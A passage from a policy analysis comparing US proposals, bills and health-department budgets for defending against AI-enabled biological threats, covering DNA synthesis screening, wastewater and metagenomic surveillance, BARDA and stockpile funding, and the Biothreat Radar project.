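CSIS called this a "high-return, low-cost" policy but gave no figure. It did give figures for biological work that could be misused. The American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and had a budget of $60 million, whereas in 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. The scientists were experts doing medical research, so the comparison is little evidence of what a novice could do, but it supports the claim that money has become less of an obstacle.

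### A $10 billion programme

The oldest of the eight documents, *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, has the highest annual price. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former politicians and officials then chaired by Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, published it in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. The report took the Moon landings as its model and proposed to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030.

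More than 125 experts helped the Commission choose fifteen technology priorities. These priorities ranged from vaccines for prototype pathogens, which scientists could develop in advance and adapt to a related virus, to better protective equipment and buildings in which disease spreads less easily. The Commission set goals that outsiders could check. Every household would have rapid tests within days of the detection of a new pathogen, treatments would already exist, and developing and distributing a vaccine would take weeks instead of years.

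The Commission proposed that a Deputy Assistant to the President on the National Security Council lead the programme. The White House budget office would gather the relevant spending into a single cross-agency budget, so that Congress could see how the parts fitted together. Congress would appropriate money for several years at a time, because agencies need years to develop and buy vaccines and detection systems, and because companies are more likely to invest when they can predict demand. The Commission estimated that the most ambitious version would cost about $10 billion a year.

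It defended that price by comparing it with the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, which it projected at more than $16 trillion. On those figures, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another loss that large by about one in 1,600. Almost any programme that worked would meet that threshold, but the calculation doesn't show that this one would work, or that $10 billion is a better figure than $5 billion or $20 billion.

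In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added AI to the programme as its sixteenth priority. The Commission, by then based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wanted investment in AI for spotting unusual patterns of disease, discovering drugs and tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. It also asked for ways to mark AI-designed sequences, secure facilities for testing models, and screening that adapts as designs change. Researchers had shown in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them.

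The Commission said the United States had "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate such risks, but it attached no sum, lead agency or date to the new priority and left it unclear whether the original $10 billion would cover the work. Its account of the threat relied on trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans with a model's help. It did not mention the laboratory trial of novices, whose results were far less striking. The case for using AI in detection and drug discovery does not depend on how much models help novices.

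The Commission cites Cassidy Nelson's paper *ADAPT* (2026), which proposes a programme to detect AI-enabled pathogens specifically, a narrower aim than the Commission's.

### A trust fund for early warning

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) offer the longest list, with more than 60 recommendations, in *Deterrence by Resilience*, which they wrote at Harvard's Belfer Center and published in August. Governments usually deter an attack by making it hard to carry out or by threatening to punish the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that both methods are weak in biology because the tools are spreading and a government may be unable to prove who was responsible. A country can still make an attack less rewarding by detecting it early, treating people quickly and recovering well.

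This reasoning applies better to a state seeking a military advantage than to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, because such a group might be satisfied with a smaller outbreak. But early detection and fast vaccines save lives even if they deter nobody.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' plans for detection are their most detailed. The National Wastewater Surveillance System, which looks for pathogens in sewage, covers about 42% of the US population and can give four to seven days' warning before cases surge. But it mostly tests for known pathogens, so it could miss an engineered one. Within five years, their plan would have every site use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for listed germs, and would provide next-day sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80% of the population. The defence and health departments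 would jointly maintain the requirements, and private firms would build and run most of the system under contract.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose that Congress pay for it through a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, modelled on one that pays for part of Medicare. The wastewater system began with emergency COVID-19 money and has never had a permanent budget, and a company will hesitate to build laboratories for a customer that might lose its funding next year. The fund's money would come from mandatory appropriations, so it would not have to compete with other programmes every year. Agencies could sign contracts lasting five to ten years, states and cities would receive matching grants, and the fund would automatically release extra money once an outbreak crossed a set threshold.

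Of the eight documents, this one gives the fullest answer to where the money would come from. But its consolidated list of recommendations gives no dollar figure for the fund or anything else. Some of its targets are specific enough for a budget office to estimate their cost, unlike a call to "invest". Congress would still have to decide how much to put into the fund and, because the fund would be mandatory, give up some of its yearly control over the total.

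Several of their other recommendations would create or expand public bodies:

- A reserve of private laboratory, computing and manufacturing capacity would work like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the government for emergencies. Companies would receive standby payments or other contract incentives.
- A National Institute for Bioresilience would train and test biological AI models, with thousands of advanced chips and its own collections of data.
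- The intelligence agencies' research on signs of genetic engineering, a programme called FELIX, would become a permanent service for attribution. It has shown that the method can work, but no agency has yet turned it into an operational capability.

Putting one body in charge may not be enough to get these proposals carried out. A centre in the Department of Homeland Security has been responsible for coordinating biological monitoring since 2007, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge its mandate ineffective. They blame its lack of power over the agencies whose data it needs, and want it restructured so that it can set binding rules for sharing data.

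### Rules for AI developers

The Belfer group also wants Congress to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. Companies whose models cross certain thresholds would have to test them for biological misuse before release, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents. A federal body could fine companies that did not comply. If Congress did not want to create a new body, it could give these powers to CAISI, which can now examine models only when developers agree.

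Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes a two-part framework covering biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. Under the first part, developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The second part is about how society could prepare for the remaining threats, particularly biological and cyber ones. There is no sum for that preparation in the Research Service's account.

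CSIS reports that Vice President JD Vance, among others, is sceptical when companies ask for regulation of their own industry, because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups often cannot. CSIS answers that biological weapons are a special case, and notes that even Mark Zuckerberg, who usually opposes AI regulation, has accepted that they deserve attention. The objection still matters to the details of regulation, because a threshold based on dangerous biological capability would affect different companies from one based on size alone. The Belfer group would also regulate smaller models if they had particular biological capabilities or had been trained on biological data.

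Enforcing such rules would also take public money. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want special hiring and pay arrangements so that the responsible office can compete with technology companies for staff.

### The eight proposals compared

In the table, "none" means that the document, or the summary of it named in the first column, gives none.

| Proposal | Main request | Named owner | Price | Source of money | Deadline | Measurable result |
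|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025, as summarised by Hopkins | Enforced DNA screening for federally funded buyers; data-sharing between suppliers; model tests | OSTP for data-sharing; CAISI and security agencies for tests | None | None | 1 August 2025 for the screening framework, under an earlier executive order; none for the rest | None |
| Biotechnology commission, April 2025, as summarised by the National Law Review and NTI | A national push in biotechnology, with one recommendation on safe research | A new White House office | At least $15 billion over five years, for biotechnology | Federal spending, with private capital to follow | None, beyond the five-year spending period | None |
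| CSIS, 2025, executive summary | Funds for NIST and CAISI; tests of design tools; AI-enabled screening | NIST, CAISI and OSTP | None | Agency budgets | None | None |
| NTI, September 2025 | A national agency; biosecurity innovation; reviews and screening; support for CAISI | The new agency; CAISI | $150–300 million over five years, plus at least $8 million a year for CAISI; no price for the agency | 1–2% of federal biotechnology investment; a yearly allocation for CAISI | None | None, apart from the share of spending |
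| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, January 2021 | Fifteen defensive technologies | A Deputy Assistant to the President | About $10 billion a year | Multi-year appropriations | 2030 | Household tests within days; vaccines within weeks |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | AI as a sixteenth priority | None | None | Governments, industry and international partners | None | None |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, August 2026, recommendations | National monitoring, attribution, reserve capacity; rules for AI and DNA | Defence and health departments for monitoring; CAISI or a new body for AI rules | None | A trust fund for monitoring | Five years for sequencing targets | Next-day sequencing at sites covering 80% of the population |
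| Anthropic, June 2026, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service | Duties for AI developers; preparation by society | An unnamed government agency | None | None | None | None |

Six of the eight proposals call for public money, and three of those give an amount. The amounts range from $8 million to $10 billion a year, but they cover different work. The smaller, from NTI, would support one office's work on standards, while the larger, from the Commission, would pay for vaccines, sequencing, data systems and much else across the country.

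Five of the eight proposals include rules that would bind companies or researchers. The biotechnology commission, NTI and the Belfer group want public money as well. The other two proposals, the AI Action Plan and Anthropic's framework, include no request for public money as described above. Under its "Invest in Biosecurity" heading, the AI Action Plan assigns work to agencies but offers them no additional resources.

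Across four of the proposals, CAISI's tasks include testing language models and biological design tools, writing safety standards and possibly regulating the industry. Only NTI proposes a budget for it, so CAISI could end up with several unfunded duties.

The two documents with checkable results, the Apollo Program and the Belfer plan, are also the two that would build physical systems on a national scale. This is probably partly because success is easier to define for a sewage-monitoring network than for a programme of model tests, where a good year may be one in which nothing happens. Proposers could still set targets for testing, such as the number of models CAISI examines before release or the time it takes to report on each.

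### The open letter and the screening bill

Mandatory DNA screening has the widest support of any single measure here. On 3 June 2026, AI companies, biotechnology developers, life scientists and other experts published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. This open letter called for Congress to make screening compulsory for orders and for the equipment that makes DNA. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's citation of the letter names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the first signatory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the signatories also included some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that already has a common protocol for screening orders and customers.

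Suppliers that already screen have a reason to ask for a legal duty, because they bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid, and a general rule would remove that disadvantage. AI companies have a different interest. Screening might stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence even if a model had helped design it, and the suppliers would pay for the check.

The main bill on the subject is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. It would put the Commerce Department in charge of regulating DNA synthesis. Suppliers would have to screen sequences and customers, and the government would maintain a list of sequences of concern. According to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking website, the bill also covers companies that make or resell synthesis equipment for customers in the United States, including benchtop machines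 that let laboratories print their own DNA.

*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, describes how enforcement would work. Suppliers would go through formal assessments, with audits and adversarial testing (attempts to get a dangerous order past the checks). The bill would also order a review of the government's biosecurity powers, to simplify a system now divided among many agencies. It would create a regulatory "sandbox" where companies could try new methods under supervision.

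The bill would apply more widely than the White House policy of November 2026, which binds recipients of federal life-sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers. That policy doesn't cover a private company with no federal research money, but the bill would bar such a company from buying from an unscreened supplier. None of the summaries mentions money for Commerce to update the list and oversee the audits.

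Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect screening to take up a larger share of suppliers' budgets as other costs fall, and suggest that Congress consider tax refunds or subsidies. If Congress adopted either, taxpayers would bear some of the cost of a measure that looks nearly free to them.

### Other bills in the 119th Congress

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list bills up to July 2026 in a table that summarises each one and shows whether it had reached a markup, the committee meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward. The stages below come from that table, except for S. 3952, which the Congressional Research Service describes.

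| Bill | What it would order | Authorised sum in the summaries | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | None mentioned | No markup or floor vote |
| H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | NIST standards and benchmarks for screening | None mentioned | Markup, no floor vote |
| S. 4363, Engineering Biology Readiness Act | A review of risks from engineered biology and of gaps in US preparedness | None mentioned | No markup or floor vote |
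| S. 4069 and H.R. 7907, AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | NIST standards that make biological data usable by AI models | None mentioned | No markup or floor vote |
| S. 3952 | NIST standards and evaluation tools for AI, with protection against chemical and biological misuse | None mentioned | Introduced; no later step mentioned |

A short summary can leave out a sum, so the third column is weaker evidence than each bill's text would be. Even so, it is fairly clear that these bills would order rules, standards and studies, and that in most cases NIST would do the work.

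S. 4363 comes closest to addressing cost. It would have agencies look for gaps in preparedness and recommend changes to laws, research priorities and programmes, along with the funding those changes would need. The immediate result would be a report, but costed recommendations could give Congress something to fund later.

S. 4069 is only partly a defensive bill. Its main purpose is to help American scientists train AI models on better data. That data could be used for harmful design work as well as vaccine research. Hopkins recommends controlled access to data that could increase the risk of a pandemic, such as data on how pathogens spread or evade immunity. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly want federal rules that sort biological datasets by risk.

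Some recommendations of the biotechnology commission have also become bills. S. 1387 and H.R. 2756 would set up a national biotechnology coordination office, and S. 4770 and H.R. 9307 would create the "Web of Biological Data", a single portal for researchers run by the Department of Energy. None of the four had reached a markup by July. H.R. 10197, a bill on DNA screening, is missing from the Belfer group's biosecurity table. Its number is higher than any in the table, so it was probably introduced too late to be included.

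The biosecurity table has 19 entries for the 119th Congress, some of which cover both a bill and its companion in the other chamber. Two had reached a markup, and none had reached a floor vote. Of the ten entries for the previous Congress, two reached a floor vote. One would have barred federal contracts with certain foreign biotechnology companies, and the other would have required Senate approval of any World Health Organization pandemic agreement. Neither concerned AI or DNA screening. The table is representative, not complete, but it shows no screening or AI-biosecurity bill close to passing on its own.

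### Defence acts and the end of the Congress

A bill's own record can make its ideas look less successful than they are, because Congress often passes small measures as parts of larger ones, commonly the annual defence authorisation act. Such an act created the biotechnology commission. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also refer to restrictions on buying from named Chinese biotechnology companies that Congress enacted through a defence authorisation act, yet their table shows no markup or vote for S. 3469, the separate bill on that subject in the 119th Congress. Both measures suit a defence act, since one set up a temporary body and the other limited what agencies may buy, but neither is a programme to defend against AI-enabled threats.

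Proposals can also stall after being added to a larger bill. In 2023, senators added a DNA-screening bill by John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd to their package to renew the main US pandemic preparedness law, according to the Washington Examiner. The package reached a markup in the Senate but never got a floor vote, and the screening provisions went no further as part of it.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it will get a new number and go back to committee, and cosponsors will have to sign on again. Until January, supporters of S. 3741 and the other bills can try to attach their text to a bill that is advancing.

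A House committee marked up the bill on NIST screening standards in the 118th Congress as H.R. 9194, but it lapsed in January 2025 without a floor vote. Its supporters reintroduced it as H.R. 3029, which by July 2026 had also reached committee markup but not a floor vote.

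## What US budget records show

Most of those bills would have supplied no money even if Congress had passed them. American biodefence gets most of its civilian funding through the annual appropriations act for the labour, health and education departments. The budget records show a large and fairly stable programme, whose main countermeasure lines grew by about 6% between fiscal 2023 and 2026, but very little of it is specifically a response to AI. The closest is an early-warning project called Biothreat Radar, for which the President requested an extra $45 million for fiscal 2027. Congress had not appropriated that money by mid-November 2026.

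### The main accounts, 2025 to 2027

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the health department's emergency agency. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies for late-stage development of vaccines, drugs and tests. BARDA also runs Project BioShield, which buys the finished products when the government is almost the only customer. The Strategic National Stockpile stores them and replaces them when they expire. A separate agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), does much of the outbreak detection.

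Most of the figures below come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The 2025 requests for individual programmes come from *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024) by the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks an unconfirmed amount.

| Account and fiscal year | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
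|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR in total, 2025 | 3,768 | 3,631 | 3,828 | 3,628 |
| ASPR in total, 2026 | 2,826 | 3,510 | 3,617 | 3,693 |
| ASPR in total, 2027 | 3,337 | About 3,650 | – | None by 16 November |
| BARDA, including BioShield and influenza, 2025 | 2,118 | – | – | 2,148 |
| BARDA, including BioShield and influenza, 2026 | 1,783 | – | – | 2,208 |
| BARDA, including BioShield and influenza, 2027 | 1,793 | – | – | None by 16 November |
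| BioShield alone, 2025 | 820 | – | – | 825 |
| BioShield alone, 2026 | 725 | – | – | 850 |
| BioShield alone, 2027 | 725 | Above 850 | – | None by 16 November |
| Stockpile, 2025 | 965 | – | – | 980 |
| Stockpile, 2026 | 750 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Stockpile, 2027 | 1,000 | Above 1,000 | – | None by 16 November |
| CDC Biothreat Radar, increase for 2027 | 45 | Supports the request | – | None by 16 November |

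The table covers only the health department. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security have their own biodefence programmes, so the national total is higher. The BARDA and stockpile rows include staff salaries, although the 2026 requests may omit some of them.

In both completed years, ASPR's final total fell outside the range of the earlier proposals. For 2025, Congress gave ASPR slightly less than the President, the House or the Senate had proposed. For 2026, in Public Law 119-75, it provided more than any of them had proposed, and $867 million more than the President had requested. A proposed cut or increase is therefore weak evidence of what an agency will receive. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a $361 million cut to BARDA in the 2026 request in discussing who would pay for the work of new biosecurity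 companies. Congress rejected that cut and raised BARDA's research budget from $1,015 million to $1,050 million.

The 2027 request proposes similar cuts. BARDA's research budget would fall to $760 million and BioShield's to $725 million. It would also eliminate a $10 million item for "Disease X", the usual name for an unidentified future pathogen.

The titles of budget lines can mislead. The request would raise the line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from $2.4 million to $327 million. ASPR says it would use the money to run a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the raw materials for critical medicines. The reserve could help in many emergencies, but it is part of an effort to make more drugs in the United States and has no particular connection to engineered pathogens.

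### Where the 2027 money stands

The President sent his budget request to Congress in April 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 9 June by 34 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, reported at the time that the Senate had planned to start work on its own bills that month but had postponed that work indefinitely.

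The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), lists an extra $105 million for developing and buying medical countermeasures and $184 million more for CDC programmes that deal with readiness and emerging threats. But *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that ASPR and CDC would both lose money overall. ASPR would lose $44 million, because a $237 million cut to hospital preparedness would outweigh the increases for BioShield and the stockpile. CDC would lose about $1 billion, leaving it with $8.1 billion.

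The Senate committee released its bill on 16 November, nearly seven weeks into the fiscal year. *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy organisation KFF, still used 2026 as the latest final year for comparison, so no full-year appropriation for 2027 existed at that point. Until one passes, these programmes depend on continuing resolutions, which usually rule out new activities.

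The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding, while the House bill provides $189.3 billion. The two totals may not cover the same items, but the Senate probably leaves more room for health programmes. The statement's tables would also carry more legal weight than usual, because KFF notes that section 236 of the accompanying bill requires agencies to spend the money in the amounts shown there. If both chambers accepted that provision, funding for a defensive project would be better protected if the project had its own row than if it shared one with other work.

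### What the health agencies say they need

By 15 March each year, ASPR must by law publish a five-year estimate of what it would cost to develop, buy and store the countermeasures the country needs. After the March 2024 edition, the next did not come out until July 2026. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates the need at $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029 across ASPR, CDC, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

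The officials who prepared this professional-judgement budget did not weigh countermeasures against other uses of public money. ASPR (2026) announced it as a guide to long-term planning alongside the President's budget. The estimates begin in 2027, and the figures for earlier years are amounts that Congress had enacted or the President had requested.

| Fiscal years 2027 to 2029, in billions of dollars | Estimated need | Funding if flat at the 2026 request | Gap |
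|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield | 33.2 | 5.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 6.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| NIH | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| FDA | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 53.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 |

The totals are sums of the yearly figures in the original document. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, gave the need as $53.3 billion, which does not match the $33.5 billion gap it reported. It also reported that CDC's share would be 388% higher than under flat funding, but the yearly figures give an increase of about 90%.

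The flat-funding column starts from the President's 2026 request, although Congress later enacted more. For BARDA, the President requested about $1.8 billion and Congress enacted about $2.2 billion. Using the enacted amounts for BARDA and the stockpile reduces the three-year gap by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion. BARDA's estimated need for 2027 alone is $13.7 billion, nearly eight times the 2026 request and about six times the enacted amount.

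Pandemic influenza would receive more money than any other single threat, followed by drug-resistant infections. Over the five years, $2.95 billion would go to Ebola and related viruses, $2.26 billion to smallpox, and $1.4 billion to anthrax. The plan has no category for AI-enabled threats. But about 65% of the total would go to emerging diseases and to technologies that work against many threats, such as broad-spectrum antivirals and vaccine platforms that developers can adapt quickly. These technologies would be useful against an engineered virus whether or not its maker had used AI.

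Part of the need arises because, once BARDA has developed a product and bought the first supplies, the stockpile has to pay for replacements as they expire. ANTHIM, an anthrax treatment that moved to the stockpile in 2025, cost the stockpile nothing that year, but ASPR estimates that it will need $112.5 million a year from 2027. As many as eleven more products could follow by 2029, and ASPR warns that those without a commercial market may disappear if the stockpile can't afford them. A programme that funds a drug's development without planning for replacement purchases could therefore lose the drug even if it works.

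Past estimates have had little visible effect on appropriations. An earlier edition estimated BARDA's research needs for 2025 at $8,851 million, and Congress provided $1,015 million, or 11% of that. According to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), BioShield received about half of its estimated need and the stockpile about 62%. The Alliance was lobbying for more money but asked for only $1,400 million for BARDA's research, so it evidently did not expect Congress to treat the estimates as a target.

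The estimates also don't show what Congress should buy first if it can fund only part of the list. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan of action. His criticism matters because most years' increases are tiny compared with the gap. A ranked list of what another $100 million, $500 million or $1 billion would buy might influence Congress more than a total it has never come close to meeting.

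### The 2021 plan and the small increases that followed

The Biden White House had already sought money on a comparable scale. In September 2021 it published the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which put the cost of better vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Congress did not fund the plan as a package.

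The existing accounts continued to grow slightly. BARDA's research budget rose from $950 million in 2023 to $1,050 million in 2026, BioShield's from $820 million to $850 million, and the stockpile's from $965 million to about $1 billion. Together they grew by $165 million, or 6%, before adjusting for inflation. That increase is less than 3% of even the lower yearly cost of the plan. The comparison is rough, since the plan covered much more than these programmes and some of the increase would probably have happened without it.

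Axios (2024) reported that the March 2024 spending package included a $65 million increase for BARDA and $15 million for the stockpile, which Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed. The package also took back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money. It was unclear where those cuts would fall, but Axios named genomic sequencing and contact tracing as possible targets. The government would soon propose expanding sequencing through Biothreat Radar.

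### Biothreat Radar

The "early-warning biothreat radars" in Rock-Torcivia's account of the House bill refer to Biothreat Radar, a CDC project to look for dangerous pathogens in samples from travellers and from patients in the United States. It would use metagenomic sequencing, so it could detect a pathogen that nobody thought to test for.

CDC's Biothreat Radar Detection System entered the budget through the President's request for fiscal 2026, published in May 2025. The AI Action Plan followed two months later, and its three biosecurity actions do not include the system. Interest in the technology began earlier, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had included sequencing in its 2021 programme.

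The fullest public case for the project based on AI came after the announcement. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, argued that AI might put virus design within reach of more people, and cited the models' high scores on the virology exam. He works at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that develops this kind of monitoring. He proposed up to $100 million a year for a national system with Biothreat Radar at its centre, and gave a breakdown of the $80 million that would go to CDC:

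- $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, with results within a day. Grimm calculates that this could detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers.
- $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports. This would cover a different set of pathogens from the swabs and could detect them before 0.04% of travellers had become infected.
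- $26 million would pay for sequencing respiratory samples that had tested negative for known pathogens at commercial laboratories.

The detection figures come from simulations, so they show what the system might achieve if it worked as designed. Grimm also wanted CDC to publish the data within 24 hours so that companies and researchers could build tools to analyse them. *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, from rebuilding.tech, recommended starting smaller, using partnerships with companies to sequence 10 to 20% of the samples CDC already collects from travellers and wastewater.

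For 2027, the President requested $45 million more for the project, a little over half of what Grimm wanted to give CDC. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* places the increase in two existing programmes, one for travel and port health and one for advanced molecular detection, which will make the money harder to track. CDC describes the request as continuing the project, which suggests that some work has begun, but its 2026 spending on the project is unconfirmed.

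The House committee supports the request to "fully fund" the project. The Senate's position is unconfirmed. KFF's analysis of the Senate bill deals with global health, where CDC's funding would stay flat, and does not mention the radar. It is too early to count the project as a success, because although it has an owner, a stated task and one committee's backing, it has no confirmed appropriation for 2027. Even the full $45 million would cover only a year.

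CDC could also gain the new project while losing some of the samples it needs. Grimm lists the national wastewater network among the government's valuable sources of samples. Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* reports that money for the network is running out despite support from both parties. In March 2026 Senators Tim Scott and Cory Booker introduced the PREDICT Act to expand the network through grants to states and cities. The article also cites a RAND estimate that the network could produce a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. If Congress funded the radar but let the network shrink, overall detection could get worse even as the budget line for early warning appeared to grow.

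The rest of CDC's budget is difficult to compare across years. The President requested $5.5 billion for the agency in 2027, but the Congressional Research Service notes that he also proposed moving several CDC programmes to other agencies, so some of the apparent cut would be a transfer. The House bill keeps those programmes at CDC, according to NACCHO, which represents local health departments. Comparing the President's request with the House bill without adjusting for the transfers would exaggerate how much more the House wants to spend on CDC's work.

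### A dispute over NIH money

Money can also be redirected after Congress approves it. Law360's *Lawmakers Say DOD To Divert NIH Funds For Defense Budget* reports that the top Democrats on the House and Senate Appropriations Committees accuse the Department of Defense of trying to "siphon" billions of dollars from NIH. They say Congress intended the money for biomedical research and that the department would use it to supplement its own budget.

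This account comes from the administration's opponents. The terms of the 2026 arrangement for infectious-disease research and the two departments' reasons for it remain unconfirmed. Cooperation between the departments would not be unusual in itself. ASPR describes the Department of War's countermeasure programmes as integral to the wider effort, and some treatments for Ebola and related viruses begin in military or NIH research before BARDA takes them on.

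The effect of a transfer on biodefence would depend on how the military spent the money. Much of the benefit might remain if it bought vaccines that civilians could also receive. If it spent the money on unrelated defence work, the NIH appropriation would overstate US spending on health research. NIH accounted for about $2.9 billion of the health agencies' countermeasure funding in 2025, so moving even $1 billion of that would matter more than anything in the Biothreat Radar request.

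### What counts as a response to AI?

People who disagree about whether the government is funding AI biosecurity may be counting different things. The Effective Altruism Forum post identifies the general budgets of BARDA, CDC and other agencies as possible sources of money for companies that defend against engineered threats. CSIS wants money for specific work on AI and biology at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Readers can draw very different conclusions from the health budget depending on which approach they take.

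| What counts | Amount in the health accounts |
|---|---|
| All countermeasure work at ASPR, NIH, CDC and FDA | $6.7 billion enacted for 2025 |
| Growth in BARDA research, BioShield and the stockpile since 2023 | $165 million a year by 2026 |
| A new project that advocates supported because of AI, whatever its official purpose | $45 million requested for Biothreat Radar in 2027, none confirmed as enacted |
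| Lines labelled for AI-enabled biological threats | None in the accounts compared here |

The broad count is defensible because a vaccine works the same way whether its target evolved in a bat or came from a laboratory, and a government preparing for AI-enabled attacks would need most of what BARDA already buys. Counting only programmes labelled "AI" could also encourage agencies to add the label to programmes they were going to run anyway.

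But that count cannot show whether anyone acted on the proposals, because most of the $6.7 billion goes to programmes that existed before 2023. Counting all of it would imply that AI biosecurity had received billions of dollars before most of its advocates had written anything. It could also make a fall in preparedness look like a success, since a cut to BARDA would still leave more than $1 billion to report.

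The labelled count can leave out relevant projects. ASPR's budget justification refers to AI as a tool for finding new drugs, and CDC expects to use AI to analyse data from its radar project. Neither agency presents AI as the threat that the money is meant to counter. CDC states that the radar is for threats "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or intentional", so a strict count would exclude it even though it could detect the kind of pathogen Grimm worries about.

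New money for a recently proposed task is the most useful evidence of whether proposals become programmes. The health accounts contain one plausible case, Biothreat Radar, which Congress has yet to act on. This evidence is imperfect because officials rarely explain which argument persuaded them. The radar's supporters may have cared mainly about influenza or the next coronavirus, and the project entered the budget before the most detailed argument based on AI risks appeared. The broad count is more useful for judging how well the country could cope with an attack, although it needs to be combined with evidence about what the money has produced.

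### From budget lines to working products

ASPR publishes some of that evidence. By January 2026, BARDA's funding had contributed to 109 approvals and similar decisions by the FDA. Since 2007, BARDA has invested in 39 products through BioShield, and 27 of them have reached the stockpile or a reserve that the manufacturer keeps for the government. In 2025 it supported ten newly licensed countermeasures, against a target of four, but missed its target of having one new product ready for the FDA to consider for emergency use. BARDA has also started a project to develop metagenomic tests that could win regulatory approval. Such tests would be useful against an unfamiliar pathogen.

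These are real achievements, and most of the AI-specific proposals have achieved less. But counts of products and approvals don't measure how quickly the government could respond to a new threat. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine may be useless against a different virus. Defence against an engineered pathogen would also depend on how long it took to identify the pathogen, adapt a vaccine and distribute it.

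An appropriation also shows how much an agency may commit, but not who received the money or when. The Senate committee's statement directs each department to report at the end of the fiscal year on every competitive grant programme, including who received awards, how much they received and how the department chose them. Agencies would also have to submit an operating plan within 45 days of the act becoming law. Outsiders could use those reports to check whether Biothreat Radar's $45 million had gone to airport sampling, laboratory equipment or staff if CDC listed it separately from the two larger programmes that contain the money. Otherwise, they would have to ask CDC.

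## Case history: US rules on synthetic DNA and high-risk research

Synthetic DNA barely appears in those budget records, but screening it is one of the few AI-biosecurity proposals that the US government has made binding. Presidents Biden and Trump both required scientists with federal grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and in November 2026 the Trump administration added outside testing and penalties. Neither president needed a new appropriation to impose the rule, because it was a condition on grants the government already funded. But the agency responsible for the testing has no identified funding for it.

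### From voluntary guidance to a condition of grants

Screening began as a voluntary practice among DNA suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private developers were writing optional screening software for suppliers. The health department issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner, and it was also voluntary.

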